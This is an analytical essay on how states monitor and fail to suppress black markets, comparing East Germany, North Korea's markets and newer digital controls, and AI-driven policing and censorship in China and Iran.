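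A failure of surveillance did not bring down the regime. Part of the trouble was that its leaders would not listen to the Stasi. Listening probably would not have saved them, though, because the Stasi could describe the shortages but could not end them. In June, Mielke himself proposed little beyond ideological firmness.

The leaders could have used force, and in 1980 Honecker had told the Polish ambassador that force had worked in 1953, 1956 and 1968. By 1989 it was much riskier. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was letting its allies choose their own course, and East Germany had accepted human-rights commitments at an international conference in Vienna. When Honecker closed the border with Czechoslovakia on 3 October, against the Stasi's advice, people the guards had turned back fought the police in Dresden for days.

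On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Local party and police officials had planned to break up the demonstration, but they had not expected so many people and did not want to act without clear backing from Berlin. Krenz, who was responsible for security, was busy with the effort to force Honecker to change course, and the order never came. In the deterrence formula, the chance of being seen was close to one for everybody on the street, but the chance that an official would act had collapsed. Eight days later, when the Politburo removed Honecker, even Mielke said they could not start shooting with tanks.

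Surveillance can still be useful to a dictatorship. The party had stayed in power for forty years, and the handbook does not treat its defeat as certain from the start. If the leadership had been willing to shoot and an ally had been willing to support it, the police might have used the same files to identify exactly whom to arrest. Theories of sudden protest are more useful than the Stasi's records for explaining why so many people joined the protests at once.

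Wagner and Hager both think consumer frustration helped bring down the regime. Wagner calls the instability that West marks created a necessary condition for the collapse, and Hager considers the shortage of cars decisive. The complaints they quote make it likely that West marks and the car shortage both mattered to people. But Wagner also writes that no other country in the Soviet bloc had a second currency as important as East Germany's, and the other communist governments fell too. That makes it hard to believe the West mark was necessary, though it may have made East Germans more willing to give up on their state.

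### Why the trade survived

The state's interest best explains the trade in West marks. The government needed hard currency, so it opened shops for people who had some and exempted its own dealers from the checks that applied to everyone else. This is the firmest of the four judgements because the evidence includes what the government set up as well as what it failed to punish.

Barter, under-the-counter sales and private repairs probably survived because too many people depended on them. The Stasi could have punished a few mechanics and shop assistants to deter the rest, but punishing all of them would have left even more cars off the road and made the public angrier about shortages. The evidence here includes no order to leave them alone, so this explanation is inferred from how the Stasi reported the problem.

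Concealment protected individual deals more than the trade as a whole. The police knew that used cars sold above the legal price, but would have struggled to prove how much cash a particular buyer had paid a particular seller. The evidence is weakest for bribery. Hotel inspectors took a share of the tips they were meant to control, but this was a small part of the economy and is little evidence of whether traders elsewhere had to pay off the police.

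## North Korea's markets up to 2019

East Germans traded illegally for car parts and coffee, but their state always supplied enough basic food. North Korea's government stopped doing so in the 1990s. Until then, most food had come as rations from the public distribution system, which relied on outside support that largely ended when the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Malay Mail (2019), reporting on a UN human rights study, the system collapsed in 1994, and provinces on the Chinese border lost their rations first. The famine that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps as many as a million. A woman from Ryanggang, one of those border provinces, told the UN's interviewers that anyone who simply did as the government ordered would starve.

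### From black market to licensed stall

Before the famine, North Korea had small, legal farmers' markets. *The Growth of the Informal Economy in North Korea* (Kim and Yang, 2015) describes how these grew into large black markets, known as jangmadang, during the famine. In 2003 the government legalised the main ones and told every town to build more. Its rules, reprinted in Beyond Parallel's *The Markets*, set 600 stalls for a town of 30,000 to 40,000 people and 2,000 for one of more than 70,000. Sellers needed a licence and paid a daily rent. People without a licence still traded illegally in residential areas and bribed local officials to leave them alone.

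Beyond Parallel is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its researchers interviewed defectors about each region's markets and then looked for the buildings on satellite images. By early 2018 they had counted 436 official markets and had images of 418 of them. Other counts range from 387 to about 480, so the number is fairly reliable.

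The project's estimate that the state earned $56.8 million a year from these markets is much less reliable. The researchers divided each market's area by the size of a small stall, then multiplied by an average rent of 1,425 won a day and 294 trading days. At the market exchange rate, that comes to about $50 per stall per year, so the total implies roughly 1.1 million stalls, or one for every 24 North Koreans. The government's rules implied about one for every 50. The method leaves no room for aisles and assumes that sellers rent every stall all year, so the state probably earned a good deal less.

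Even $56.8 million in rents was a small sum for the central government, which earned $1.3 billion from coal exports to China in 2013. The rents mattered more to local authorities. The state depended on the markets mainly to feed people it had stopped feeding, and it kept licensing the markets until the closures that followed the pandemic.

### The watchers

The markets grew under close human surveillance. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report North Korea* (2026), from a German foundation that rates governments, describes neighbourhood units called *inminban*, in which 20 to 40 families share responsibility for monitoring one another. Everyone must also belong to an official organisation from the age of seven. The Ministry of State Security, the police ministry and the Military Security Command all have their own agents, and the state also runs networks of informants.

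The state also controlled people through their workplaces. Adults had to report to their assigned jobs even when the factory had no materials and paid almost nothing. This requirement fell more heavily on men, whose movements the authorities monitored more strictly, and it helps explain why women did most of the selling.

South Korea's unification ministry surveyed 6,351 defectors and published the results in 2024. About half had experienced surveillance or searches at home, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over Half of North Korean Residents Dissatisfied with Power Succession*. More than 90 percent said life would be impossible without markets.

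### How much of their income people earned informally

Byung-Yeon Kim, the economist who estimated Soviet household spending in secondary markets, has also studied North Korea. His paper with Dongho Song, *The Participation of North Korean Households in the Informal Economy* (2008), used a survey of refugees to estimate that households earned 78 percent of their income informally. The political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland also surveyed refugees. Nearly half of those they questioned in South Korea had earned all their income from private business, and 69 percent had earned at least half of it that way, according to *Witness to Transformation*, the Acton Institute's review of their book. Estimates across such studies range from half to 90 percent, according to *Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee, 2025).

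These shares are two or three times the comparable figures for Soviet cities, but North Koreans did not necessarily trade two or three times as much. State wages were so low that even a very small market income could make up most of a family's earnings. The income of a woman who sold a few kilograms of noodles a week could count as almost entirely informal.

The surveys also overrepresent women and the border provinces. Of the 231 refugees Mun and Jung (2017) surveyed for *Dollarization in North Korea*, 77 percent were women and 76 percent came from those provinces, where only 31 percent of adults lived in 2008. Refugees may also remember North Korea more negatively than the people who stayed do.

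One macroeconomic estimate is far lower. *Estimation of Formal and Informal Sectors in Social Accounting Matrix* (Choi, 2017) put the informal sector at 18.5 percent of North Korea's total income in 2013. Part of the gap arises because that total includes the income of state firms as well as households. Border bias probably explains some of the rest. It seems safe to say that most households needed the markets to live, but not that the markets made up most of the economy.

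The trend is also uncertain. *The Evolution of the Informal Economy in North Korea* (2016) found little increase in the share of people taking part in the informal economy between 1996 and 2009, although more of them moved from farming into services and manufacturing. Daum's *Criticism of hereditary succession grows in N. Korea* reports that in the unification ministry's survey, 51.3 percent of those who left before 2012 said their main income was unofficial, compared with 68.1 percent of those who left later.

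### The currency reform of 2009

In 2007 the government began to restrict the markets again, and on 30 November 2009 it tried to take the traders' money. It announced that one new won would replace 100 old won and gave people a week to exchange their notes. Each household could exchange only 100,000 old won in cash. *Currency Reform and Orthodox Socialism in North Korea* (Frank 2009) valued that sum at about 50 euros.

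If the government had simply removed two zeros from the currency, a trader with a million old won at home would have received 10,000 new won, and prices would have fallen by the same proportion. Under the limit, she would have received only 1,000 and lost 90 percent of her savings.

State employees did much better on paper, because their wages converted at 1 to 1. A worker who had earned 3,000 old won a month would earn 3,000 new won, a hundredfold rise at the new exchange rate. Savings in state banks converted at 10 to 1, ten times the rate for cash. These terms deliberately favoured people who depended on the state over those who had earned and kept cash outside it. *The Winter of Their Discontent* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) quotes a central bank official who said the reform was aimed at curbing private trade.

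The government closed shops during the exchange, and The Japan Times' *Squeezing the merchants* (2010) reported that it had also banned foreign currency from 1 January. Mun and Jung report that in 2010 the won lost more than 80 percent against the dollar in a month and the price of rice rose by more than 50 percent, presumably at the peak. The state probably made inflation worse by promising its workers much higher wages without having any more rice to sell them.

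The richest traders escaped much of the damage because they already held yuan or dollars. RANE's *North Korea Unexpected Currency Changes* (2009), written that week, predicted that the main losers would be a middle group who saved in won. The reform therefore hurt smaller traders most, though the state had more reason to worry about the independence of wholesalers and financiers.

The currency reform made people furious. When Beyond Parallel later asked North Koreans still living in the country what had made them most hostile to the government, many named the reform. One man said officials had taken the money he had saved to start a business. The survey was very small, but defectors have told other researchers much the same.

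The government relented within weeks. RANE reported that members of the elite had complained and that the exchange limits had already risen. Later press reports, summarised by the Korea Economic Institute, put the limit at 500,000 won per person, which for a family of four was twenty times the original amount. In 2010 the government let the markets reopen. Wikiwand's *2009 North Korean currency reform* cites a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap that the state had executed Pak Nam-gi, the party's finance chief, whom it blamed for the failure.

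The table shows changes in the percentage of households' cash savings and spending that was in won, according to Mun and Jung's survey.

| Share in won | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, border provinces | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| Savings, elsewhere | 40.2% | 27.2% |
| Spending, border provinces | 76.7% | 42.1% |
| Spending, elsewhere | 71.8% | 61.3% |

Weighted by the two regions' populations, the share of spending in foreign currency rises from about 27 to 45 percent. The samples are small, with 118 people for savings and 161 for spending, but the direction is the same in every row. People nearly always bought rice with won before the reform, but used yuan for about four in ten purchases afterwards.

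The police raided money changers several times, but Mun and Jung write that both officials and citizens objected and the crackdowns soon ended. The state then began collecting foreign currency itself, much as East Germany had done through Intershop. State taxis and supermarkets accepted it, and the main mobile phone company sold handsets and top-up cards only for dollars.

The reform also gave people another reason to avoid banks, even though it had treated depositors better than people with cash. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that most North Koreans stay away from banks because they have trouble withdrawing their money and do not want to reveal their income. The government's attempt to seize private savings made surveillance harder, because people hid more of their money as yuan at home, where no state bank could record what a trader earned or whom she paid.

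### Bribes as a cost of trade and a salary

The state paid most officials, like everyone else, too little to live on, but officials could supplement their pay by taking bribes to let people break the law. Noland, in Eurasia Review's *North Korea*, says the laws on market activity expose virtually everyone to criminal charges and leave the police free to decide whom to arrest. A trader who faces a labour camp will pay a policeman much of her profit to avoid it, but he has reason to leave her enough to keep trading so that she can pay him again.

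The UN study, based on 214 interviews, concluded that the threat of arrest gave officials a powerful means of extortion. UN News' *North Koreans trapped in ‘vicious cycle of deprivation, corruption, repression’* (2019) summarises the study's finding that bribery was the main way to get food, healthcare, housing and work. Most interviewees came from two border provinces, where smuggling gave officials more opportunities to demand bribes.

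In the unification ministry's larger survey, 54 percent of those who left between 2016 and 2020 had bribed officials, compared with 14 percent of those who left before 2000. The Independent also reports that 37 percent of all respondents had lost at least 30 percent of their income to officials through bribes and unofficial levies.

People also paid to escape surveillance. "8.3 workers" paid their state employer a regular sum so that they could stay away and earn money elsewhere. *The informal economy and bribery in North Korea*, a study of 227 refugees by Byung-Yeon Kim and Koh, found that people who worked informally paid more bribes, and that those who paid bribes spent fewer hours in their state jobs. Families could bribe the *inminban* too. When the leadership sent inspection teams to fight corruption, the inspectors were often more interested in collecting bribes themselves. The government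 could not fund the courts properly, so it tacitly let judges and prosecutors sell verdicts.

Scholars disagree about whether this corruption weakened the regime. Kim and Koh think bribery undermined it by drawing labour out of the planned economy. Bertelsmann Stiftung thinks corruption does not threaten the regime's survival, because the profits ultimately flow to the more powerful. Both can be right, since the planned economy could decay while the ruling family stayed secure.

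Some North Koreans came to see small bribes as fair payment. In *Everyday Bribery in North Korea as Moral Economy*, Song, Yoon and colleagues report that interviewees who left the country early on called bribery a social evil, while those who left more recently described it as mutual aid for teachers and doctors whom the state did not pay. They interviewed only ten people, two of whom had left before 2015, so this is only weak evidence that attitudes changed.

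### The donju

Some traders became rich enough to finance the state. North Koreans call them donju, or "money masters". Kim and Yang explain that the government kept setting production targets for factories without supplying the materials to meet them, while state banks had no money to lend. Managers borrowed from the donju instead. This borrowing resembles the "loyal" corruption of Soviet managers, except that the money came from private lenders who expected a share of the profits.

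A donju could also rent a state firm's name. He hired the workers, invested his own money and ran the business, and the firm took a fee. Pavlenko had to invent a military unit to hide his construction company, but a donju could pay for cover from a real state body whose managers knew what he was doing. A 2010 law let state agencies and firms apply to set up enterprises, and Kim and Yang read it as an attempt to accommodate such arrangements.

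A donju had no legal right to the business he had paid for. In March 2008 three security agencies jointly investigated companies with private investors, and in December 2009 inspectors received orders to close private businesses. An owner therefore had good reason to hide his profits in foreign currency instead of reinvesting them, and to stay on good terms with powerful officials. *North Korean market vendors* (2008) found that the new capitalists typically had good connections with officials, though some came from underprivileged families.

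Donju also lent money, changed currency and moved cash around the country. Mobile phones made transfers much easier, because a merchant could call a partner in another city and ask him to pay someone there. Phone credit could also serve as a kind of money, since it cost dollars to buy, but it is unclear how often traders paid one another with it.

### What kept the markets open

The best explanation for the markets' survival is that the state needed them and too many people used them for it to punish everyone. The government licensed the stalls and collected rent on them, and it had no other way to feed most of the population. When it tried to suppress the traders in 2009, the resulting shortages and anger were so serious that it retreated within months.

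The evidence for bribery is almost as strong, and bribery mattered most for trade that the state had not licensed. It was more systematic than in the Soviet Union because officials at every level needed the income. Leaders may have tolerated some of it, since they did not pay their police and must have known that the police were living on bribes.

Concealment mattered more for the money than for the markets themselves, which were visible in satellite images. A policeman might know every seller on his street but not how many yuan they had at home, and a ministry in Pyongyang might not know which of its firms a donju was really running.

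## North Korea's digital controls since 2020

In 2019 North Korea's government still relied on the markets to feed most of its people. Since then it has tried again to take trade back from private sellers, this time with electronic payments, barcodes and many more cameras as well as informants. This is the nearest thing to a live test of whether digital monitoring can suppress a trade that human watchers could not. But the effect of the monitoring is hard to isolate, because over the same period the government also closed the border, opened its own grain shops and sent soldiers to search travellers for corn.

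Most news from inside the country comes from a few secret sources. ASIAPRESS (2026), a Japanese news agency, speaks to its "reporting partners" on Chinese phones smuggled into North Korea. Its 2026 survey of shops and markets draws on six of them, from four cities in the northern provinces of Ryanggang and North Hamgyong. Daily NK (2026), a news organisation in Seoul, has a network of anonymous sources who risk execution if caught. Outsiders can check very little of what these people report. Their accounts may also share the biases of the refugee surveys, such as giving too much weight to the border provinces.

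### How the controls built up

North Korea sealed its borders in early 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and was one of the last countries to reopen them, in 2023. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) describes how, within a few months of the closure, the authorities had begun a second fence along the Chinese border, with extra guard posts. Chinese goods, which had dominated the market stalls, stopped coming. When trade recovered, the government still restricted finished Chinese consumer goods and instead imported raw materials for its own factories.

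The North Korean government also set up state grain shops to replace the market trade in grain. It tried them out in 2019 and, after a party congress in January 2021, opened about 280, according to Daily NK. In ASIAPRESS's *North Korea's Economy Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (3)* (2026), Ishimaru reports that by the end of 2021 a household in three northern provinces could buy about ten days' grain a month from these shops, at two-thirds of the market price. Around January 2023 the government banned all sales of rice and corn in markets.

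At first the shops could not replace what the ban had removed. Asia Business Daily reported in June 2023 that the restrictions had worsened the food crisis, partly because people who had lived by trading could no longer afford even the cheaper state grain. Farms, farm workers and enterprises kept selling grain secretly. In 2025 the shops' supplies became steadier, and people with money could generally buy what they needed, though in the far north this was usually corn.

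The government also tried to leave farmers with nothing to sell. Jeon and Kang (2026), writing for ASIAPRESS, describe a system in which, out of every ten tonnes of grain, three go to the state, four go to nearby factories under contract and three stay with the farm. Farms now pay bonuses in cash instead of grain, so that workers have less surplus to trade. In October 2025 an inspection team arrived to oversee the harvest, and in late December guards were still searching people at the entrances to villages.

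Other goods came under similar rules. Factories must supply state stores first, and market traders have to buy most of their stock from those stores at prices the stores set. According to Ishimaru, traders can sell only goods they have registered with the market office, including where each was made, and the office tracks the registrations with barcodes. In early 2024 state stores received a price list of roughly 200 pages, apparently as a step towards uniform national prices. Inflation soon made the plan unworkable. Local price offices still set the prices in state stores, but one contact said in May 2026 that those prices changed about every two days.

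On 1 March 2026 the government banned cash in state stores and in dealings between enterprises. A campaign against private trade followed the ruling party's Ninth Congress in February. Daily NK reports that officials in South Pyongan province declared March a "month of commercial revolution", in which state shops were to "completely overwhelm" the markets. In Pyongsong, a distribution hub, inspectors searched freight vehicles, and officials visited wholesalers at home to demand that they hand over their goods to state stores at official prices, while security agents kept watch outside. Daily NK also reports that on 22 March the party committee in Songchon county threatened dismissal, prosecution and banishment for anyone who diverted even one item from a local factory to the markets.

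On 12 May the Cabinet capped the price of rice in markets. A kilogram had reached 32,600 won in the border city of Sinuiju, about three and a half times the price a year earlier. Officials visited the markets every day, and security agents inspected rice sellers' account books and seized the stock of anyone who had charged too much.

### What electronic payments reveal

If a trader is paid in cash, the police have to find the money or get someone to talk. An electronic payment leaves a record of who paid whom, how much and when, and can also show where the customer was.

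A 2021 law allowed companies other than banks to offer digital payments, and at least eight services now exist. Williams and Slavney's *More Than Smartphones* (38 North, 2026) cites a foreign visitor who saw these payments widely used in Pyongyang in May 2026, even at vegetable stalls and street food stands. The payment records help the state tax retailers and monitor prices. One service promises its users privacy through encryption, but it relies on state-issued certificates, so Williams and Slavney infer that the state can read any payment.

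In the 2010s North Koreans used phone credit as money, transferring it outside the banks. In July 2020 the government restricted these transfers so heavily that the system collapsed. The government thus removed a technology that had helped private traders before it pushed people towards one that exposes them.

The security services use payment records. When they arrest someone, the bank hands over everything it has on that person, according to a contact of ASIAPRESS. Officials also closely question people who send money from the border to other regions, because the money may have come from smugglers or from relatives who defected. In one case ASIAPRESS reported, three brokers had split their transfers from Hoeryong to Chongjin among several accounts. The authorities detained them after they contradicted one another about where the money came from. It is unclear what first made the authorities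 suspicious, but ordinary questioning seems to have settled the case.

One ASIAPRESS contact thinks the cash ban was meant to cut off the illegal trade in dollars and yuan. The state also wants that currency for itself. Some of the new payment apps let people deposit foreign cash at a fixed official rate and spend the balance on goods such as medicines, much as East Germans spent West marks at Intershop. The ban did not immediately stop the illegal trade. On 6 March people were still exchanging dollars privately, at 45,000 won to the dollar, up from 35,000 at the end of January.

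### Cameras, phone checks and corrupt officials

The most thorough study of North Korea's digital surveillance is by Williams and Slavney for 38 North, a programme of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They interviewed 40 people who had escaped to South Korea and arranged a survey of 100 people still living in the North, across ten provinces. They also went through state television footage, North Korean scientific journals and satellite images. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the survey's percentages are only a rough guide to the whole population.

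About half of the residents had seen surveillance cameras, most often in factories and government buildings. Few of the escapees, most of whom left before 2020, described cameras as being so widespread. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but state television also shows many more cameras than it did a decade ago.

Cameras matter much more to a trader if they can recognise her. Pyongyang's airport has had face recognition since 2019, and state media have announced plans to install it in shops and other public places. Citizens must also provide a photograph and fingerprints for their new identity cards, so the government could build a national database of faces. Outsiders do not know whether its cameras can check faces against those photographs. If they can, software could pick out a banned wholesaler in a crowded market; otherwise, someone watching the screen has to recognise her.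 Williams and Slavney found no evidence of a nationwide integrated system like the one in China.

Agents also stop people in the street and read the messages on their phones. They mainly look for foreign media, South Korean slang and sensitive conversations, but the same messages could show a trader's suppliers and prices. Inspectors in the markets also search phones and bags, and sometimes pose as customers, according to 38 North's *Beyond State Control*.

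Williams and Slavney also concluded that the state uses cameras to watch its own officials. Smugglers usually pay border guards to let them through, so some of the cameras on the Chinese border send their pictures to barracks, where other people can watch the guards. Many of the cameras sit inside domes that may hide where they point. These cameras are meant to raise A in the deterrence formula, the chance that an official who sees an offence acts on it. They could do this even if they never revealed a smuggler the guards had missed.

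It is unclear how well this works. A former soldier who had worked at a road checkpoint told Williams and Slavney that he and his colleagues knew the camera's blind spots. They checked papers in full view of the camera, then led travellers out of sight to take the bribe. It may also be possible to bribe the person watching the footage.

Electronic fees may do more to limit petty corruption. Market traders no longer pay staff their stall fees in cash, which should make it harder for staff to keep some of the money. After the Ninth Congress, Daily NK reported that officials who had lived on bribes and stolen goods had become much more careful. They were afraid of being denounced by someone in their own circle, not of being caught by cameras.

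### How people get round the controls

Some traders have left the market buildings and sell quietly in back alleys, which North Koreans call "grasshopper trading", or deliver goods by bicycle and motorcycle. Young people register under someone else's name if they can't get a permit. Wholesalers hide or move their stock. Some donju (private financiers) have registered with state trading companies for protection, as they did before 2020. Others have left town for weeks at a time until the campaign passes.

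After the price cap in May, rice sellers cleared their stalls and sold from their homes. Some sellers whose rice the agents had already seized fought back, and the source in North Pyongan described shouting matches and scuffles. Buyers then had trouble finding rice. The poor suffered most because they buy in small quantities.

The state's grain shops have created a resale trade. In Daily NK's *North Koreans credit rice price stability, but quality and affordability remain concerns* (2026), a Pyongyang resident estimates that three in five nearby households buy rice from the state, sell it at the market and use the money to buy corn. They do this mainly because corn is much cheaper than rice; the state's discount on rice had shrunk to 3 percent in Pyongyang by late April. At Pyongyang's market prices in late May, a family that sold one kilogram of rice could buy about three and a half kilograms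 of corn.

Some people keep payments out of their own bank records by borrowing another person's name or asking a merchant to make the transfer. Others refuse to use online banking. Underground operators move sums above 10 million won (a few hundred dollars at early 2026 rates) for a fee of about 3 percent. The authorities confiscate the full amount of any transfer they discover. An operator who had to repay customers for these losses could break even only if he lost fewer than about 3 transfers in 100, so the fee suggests that the authorities catch few of them. If customers bear the loss themselves, we can infer very little from the fee.

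Some better-off families have bought their own cameras so that they can see the police coming and hide whatever they need to. One Pyongyang resident said that nearly every market sold them. In 2023 the authorities in Hyesan, on the Chinese border, reportedly ordered people to take theirs down.

### Power cuts and empty shops

Electronic controls need electricity, and in June 2026 ASIAPRESS's northern contacts had it for only two or three hours a day. When a market's payment terminals lose power, traders go back to cash. State shops have had to install solar panels or take electricity from factories, and some officials told them to make most of their card sales in the evening, when the supply is more reliable.

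Hong and Kang report that a payment terminal in Hoeryong short-circuited on 23 July. The secret police and the ordinary police both investigated, suspecting arson, but the cause was heat and humidity. Staff had been trying to cool the machine with an electric fan. But in larger cities such as Chongjin and Hamhung, their contact said, hardly anyone carried cash any more.

Williams and Slavney also mention the cost of Chinese equipment, which North Korea must pay for in foreign currency, and mobile networks too slow to carry much video. These limits could ease, because the country began installing a faster network in late 2023 and solar panels are already common.

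A payment record also captures only what people buy through official channels. An ASIAPRESS contact said that some state shops were nearly empty, that manufactured goods were hardly selling despite Saturday discounts, and that many people still preferred the markets, where they could bargain.

### A sack of corn in Hoeryong

North Korea still relies heavily on soldiers and police at the roadside to control grain. People may carry up to 15 kilograms without permission, and more if they can show that the grain is theirs and have official approval. ASIAPRESS's *"This is going too far!" Authorities crack down hard on grain* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 soldiers at a military checkpoint stopped a woman from a village near Hoeryong and confiscated the 30 kilograms of corn she was taking to her daughter in town, although her papers were in order.

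She appealed to the city's party committee, and on 20 October its legal affairs department opened an investigation into the military unit. She complained that the soldiers had broken the state's own rules, and was not protesting against the grain monopoly itself. The party had reasons to take her side, since soldiers who steal legal grain make the policy more unpopular.

Better surveillance would not have saved her corn, because the soldiers took it even though they had her papers in front of them. A digital permit might have helped her prove her case afterwards, but only because someone with power over the soldiers was willing to listen.

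### What the digital tools added

The markets began to decline in 2020, when the border closed. The government had not yet introduced its electronic payment law, and it did not ban cash until six years later. So digital monitoring can't explain why the decline began, though it may help explain why the markets have not recovered.

| Measure | How officials enforced it | Reported digital part |
|---|---|---|
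| Border closure, 2020 | Fences, soldiers and a halt to imports | Cameras at some guard posts |
| Ban on market grain sales, around 2023 | State grain shops, removal of stalls, checkpoints | None |
| Supply through state stores | Control of factories and imports | Barcodes for registered goods |
| Cash ban, March 2026 | Orders to shops and enterprises | Central to the policy |
| Campaign after the Ninth Congress | Vehicle searches and home visits | None |
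| Rice price cap, May 2026 | Daily inspections and seizures | None |

The barcodes and the cash ban are the clearest cases of technology changing what officials could do. An inspector who scans a registered product can check its origin without relying on the seller's word. But the barcodes are useful mainly because the state already controls most legal wholesale supply. If traders could still buy freely from Chinese importers, inspectors would find far more unregistered goods than they could confiscate.

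The government otherwise relied on methods similar to those of Stalin's police. By some estimates, as many as one in 20 North Koreans plays some part in the human surveillance network. Williams and Slavney expect cameras to supplement these people's work rather than replace it, since a neighbour is more likely than a camera to notice that a family has started getting more visitors. "None" in the table means only that the accounts mention no digital tools. The police may still have used phone or bank records to choose which wholesalers to visit.

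Prices are a poor guide to how well these controls worked. Between January 2023 and June 2026, rice became 5.5 times as expensive in won, but the dollar became 8.2 times as expensive, so rice became about a third cheaper in dollars. Most of the increase in the won price seems to reflect a weaker won. *North Korean wage hike driving elevated rice prices, won devaluation* (Chung, 2026) reports that an economist at South Korea's central bank blames the government's wage increases.

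A sudden jump in prices is easier to connect with a crackdown. During the campaign in March, prices of basic goods in South Pyongan reportedly rose to three or four times their previous level, far too quickly for wages to be the main cause. But the inspections were not the only disruption. Daily NK's *North Korea halts state smuggling ahead of party congress* reports that the authorities had suspended the state's own smuggling in three border provinces in early February, which probably also reduced supplies.

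The rice cap had no lasting effect on prices. Rice in Pyongyang cost 31,500 won on 24 May, 3.7 percent less than just before the cap, according to Daily NK. By 7 June it cost more than 38,000 won across the country, and sources told Daily NK that last year's harvest was running out. The price had fallen to 31,200 won by 5 July, as other grains came into season, Daily NK found. The cap may have caused the small fall in May. But the source in North Pyongan said real prices were still rising as sales moved into people's homes, and a survey of market prices could easily have missed those sales.

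### Shrinking or moving?

Official markets have mostly stayed open. A South Korean government institute counted 414 in 2022, one fewer than in 2016, after seven openings and eight closures. More markets had expanded than shrunk. Satellite images show that several closed between 2019 and 2024, and traders can lose most of their business even where a market stays open. Many street vendors have given up, and traders have been selling their shops, including at Chongjin's Sugam Market, once a major commercial hub.

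The two news organisations disagree about whether markets still sell grain. ASIAPRESS reports that the authorities banned the trade and tore down the stalls. Daily NK quotes a Hyesan resident who prefers to buy rice at the market because she can inspect it and ask for an exchange. Regional differences alone don't explain the disagreement, since ASIAPRESS has contacts in the same province. The Cabinet's price cap supports Daily NK's account, because capping market prices would make little sense if no market sold rice. The authorities probably did ban the trade but enforced the ban unevenly, or let it lapse in some places.

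Jeon and Kang make the strongest case that the controls are working. They think the state's control over food is the tightest it has been since the famine of the 1990s. One of their contacts said that people had stopped stockpiling food because the state shops had become reliable, and that it was hard to find anyone without an official job. Jeon and Kang acknowledge that their information comes only from the north.

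The markets seem to be shrinking, and some of their trade has moved to homes and alleys. Private wholesale trade and open grain sales have very likely shrunk, because both news organisations describe traders losing their suppliers and the state shops now provide much of the grain that people used to buy from them. Probably not all of the lost trade has moved, because hiding goods costs money, which sellers add to their prices, and some customers then buy less. Nobody has measured the hidden trade, so how much of the decline it offsets is unknown.

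### Why some of the trade survives

The markets are less useful to the state than they were in 2019, when the government had no other way to feed most people. It can now sell them grain itself and keep the profit. It also earns very little from stallholders. In June 2026 the daily stall fee in Hyesan was about 1,200 won, less than the price of 40 grams of rice. But state shops still cannot supply enough of many other goods, so the government cannot yet do without private sellers.

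The police also still have too many offenders to arrest them all, if anything like three in five households resell state rice. The evidence on bribery since 2020 is thinner. Officials seem more cautious, but the soldiers at the checkpoint found a way round their camera, and most officials still need extra income.

Concealment matters more than it did before 2020. Officials could once watch most of the trade at licensed stalls, but the crackdown has pushed some of it into private homes. If a customer pays cash for rice in a kitchen, the sale won't appear in payment records, so the police still need a neighbour to report it.

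## AI monitoring in China and Iran

China already has most of the equipment that North Korea's government is still trying to install. Cameras cover its cities and most people pay for things by phone. According to The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, people need a national ID to get a SIM card or even a ticket to a comedy show. The police can therefore link most phone numbers and payments to a name, but underground banks still move billions of yuan across the border.

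Iran's government has used cameras for a narrower purpose, to catch women who break the dress code. This provides little evidence about black markets, but it does show that many women kept breaking the code even when the state could see them doing it.

### Cameras and databases

*The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written for an Australian think tank, gives the most detailed account of China's newer systems. One example is the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and by 2021 it drew on at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, ordered software that would analyse 2,300 video feeds for gathering crowds, illegally parked cars and "disorderly selling by mobile vendors".

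An unlicensed street vendor is much like a North Korean "grasshopper" trader. Traditionally, an inspector had to walk past her stall and could take a bribe to ignore it. According to Zhangjiang's procurement document, software will replace foot patrols by finding such offences and enforcing the law automatically. If it did, both D and A in the deterrence formula would rise, and there would be no inspector on the street to bribe. It is unclear whether the system works this way in practice. Ryan and colleagues suggest that it might electronically fine the owner of a badly parked car. It could identify the owner from the number plate, but it would have to recognise a street vendor by her face.

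Combining the records has been harder than collecting them. Provincial police bureaus long kept separate databases, and netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* dates the main effort to merge them to 2017. Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy beneath him. They see AI as a workaround for that problem and think it may create new vulnerabilities.

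The systems can work very well when the police already know who they are looking for. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

Chinese state media make much broader claims. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji's *AI-empowered safety* (2026) calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. Police recorded 12.8 percent fewer criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024, but one year's fall can't establish Ji's claim, since many other things changed too and the police compile the figures themselves. Online crime also remained very common. Bernama's *China records 12.8 pct drop in criminal cases* (2026) reports that police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, about 700 a day.

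### Xinjiang

The state has used these tools most harshly in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records about people and flags some of them for attention. Ryan and colleagues write that early versions misidentified some people and wrongly rated others as high risk, yet police had orders to follow the platform without question.

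Such orders push A close to one whether or not the flag is correct. They also make bribery harder, because a policeman who may not ignore a flag has nothing to sell to the person flagged. Independent researchers can hardly work in Xinjiang, so it is not known whether black markets shrank there as a result.

### Language models in censorship and police work

AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own sites, so Tencent, Baidu and other large firms sell censorship software to smaller ones. Baidu reports it has also worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases.

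Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still needed people to interpret satire, coded speech and changes in what was politically sensitive. They expect this need to shrink. For now, software's difficulty with such language may also help people who advertise illegal services in slang.

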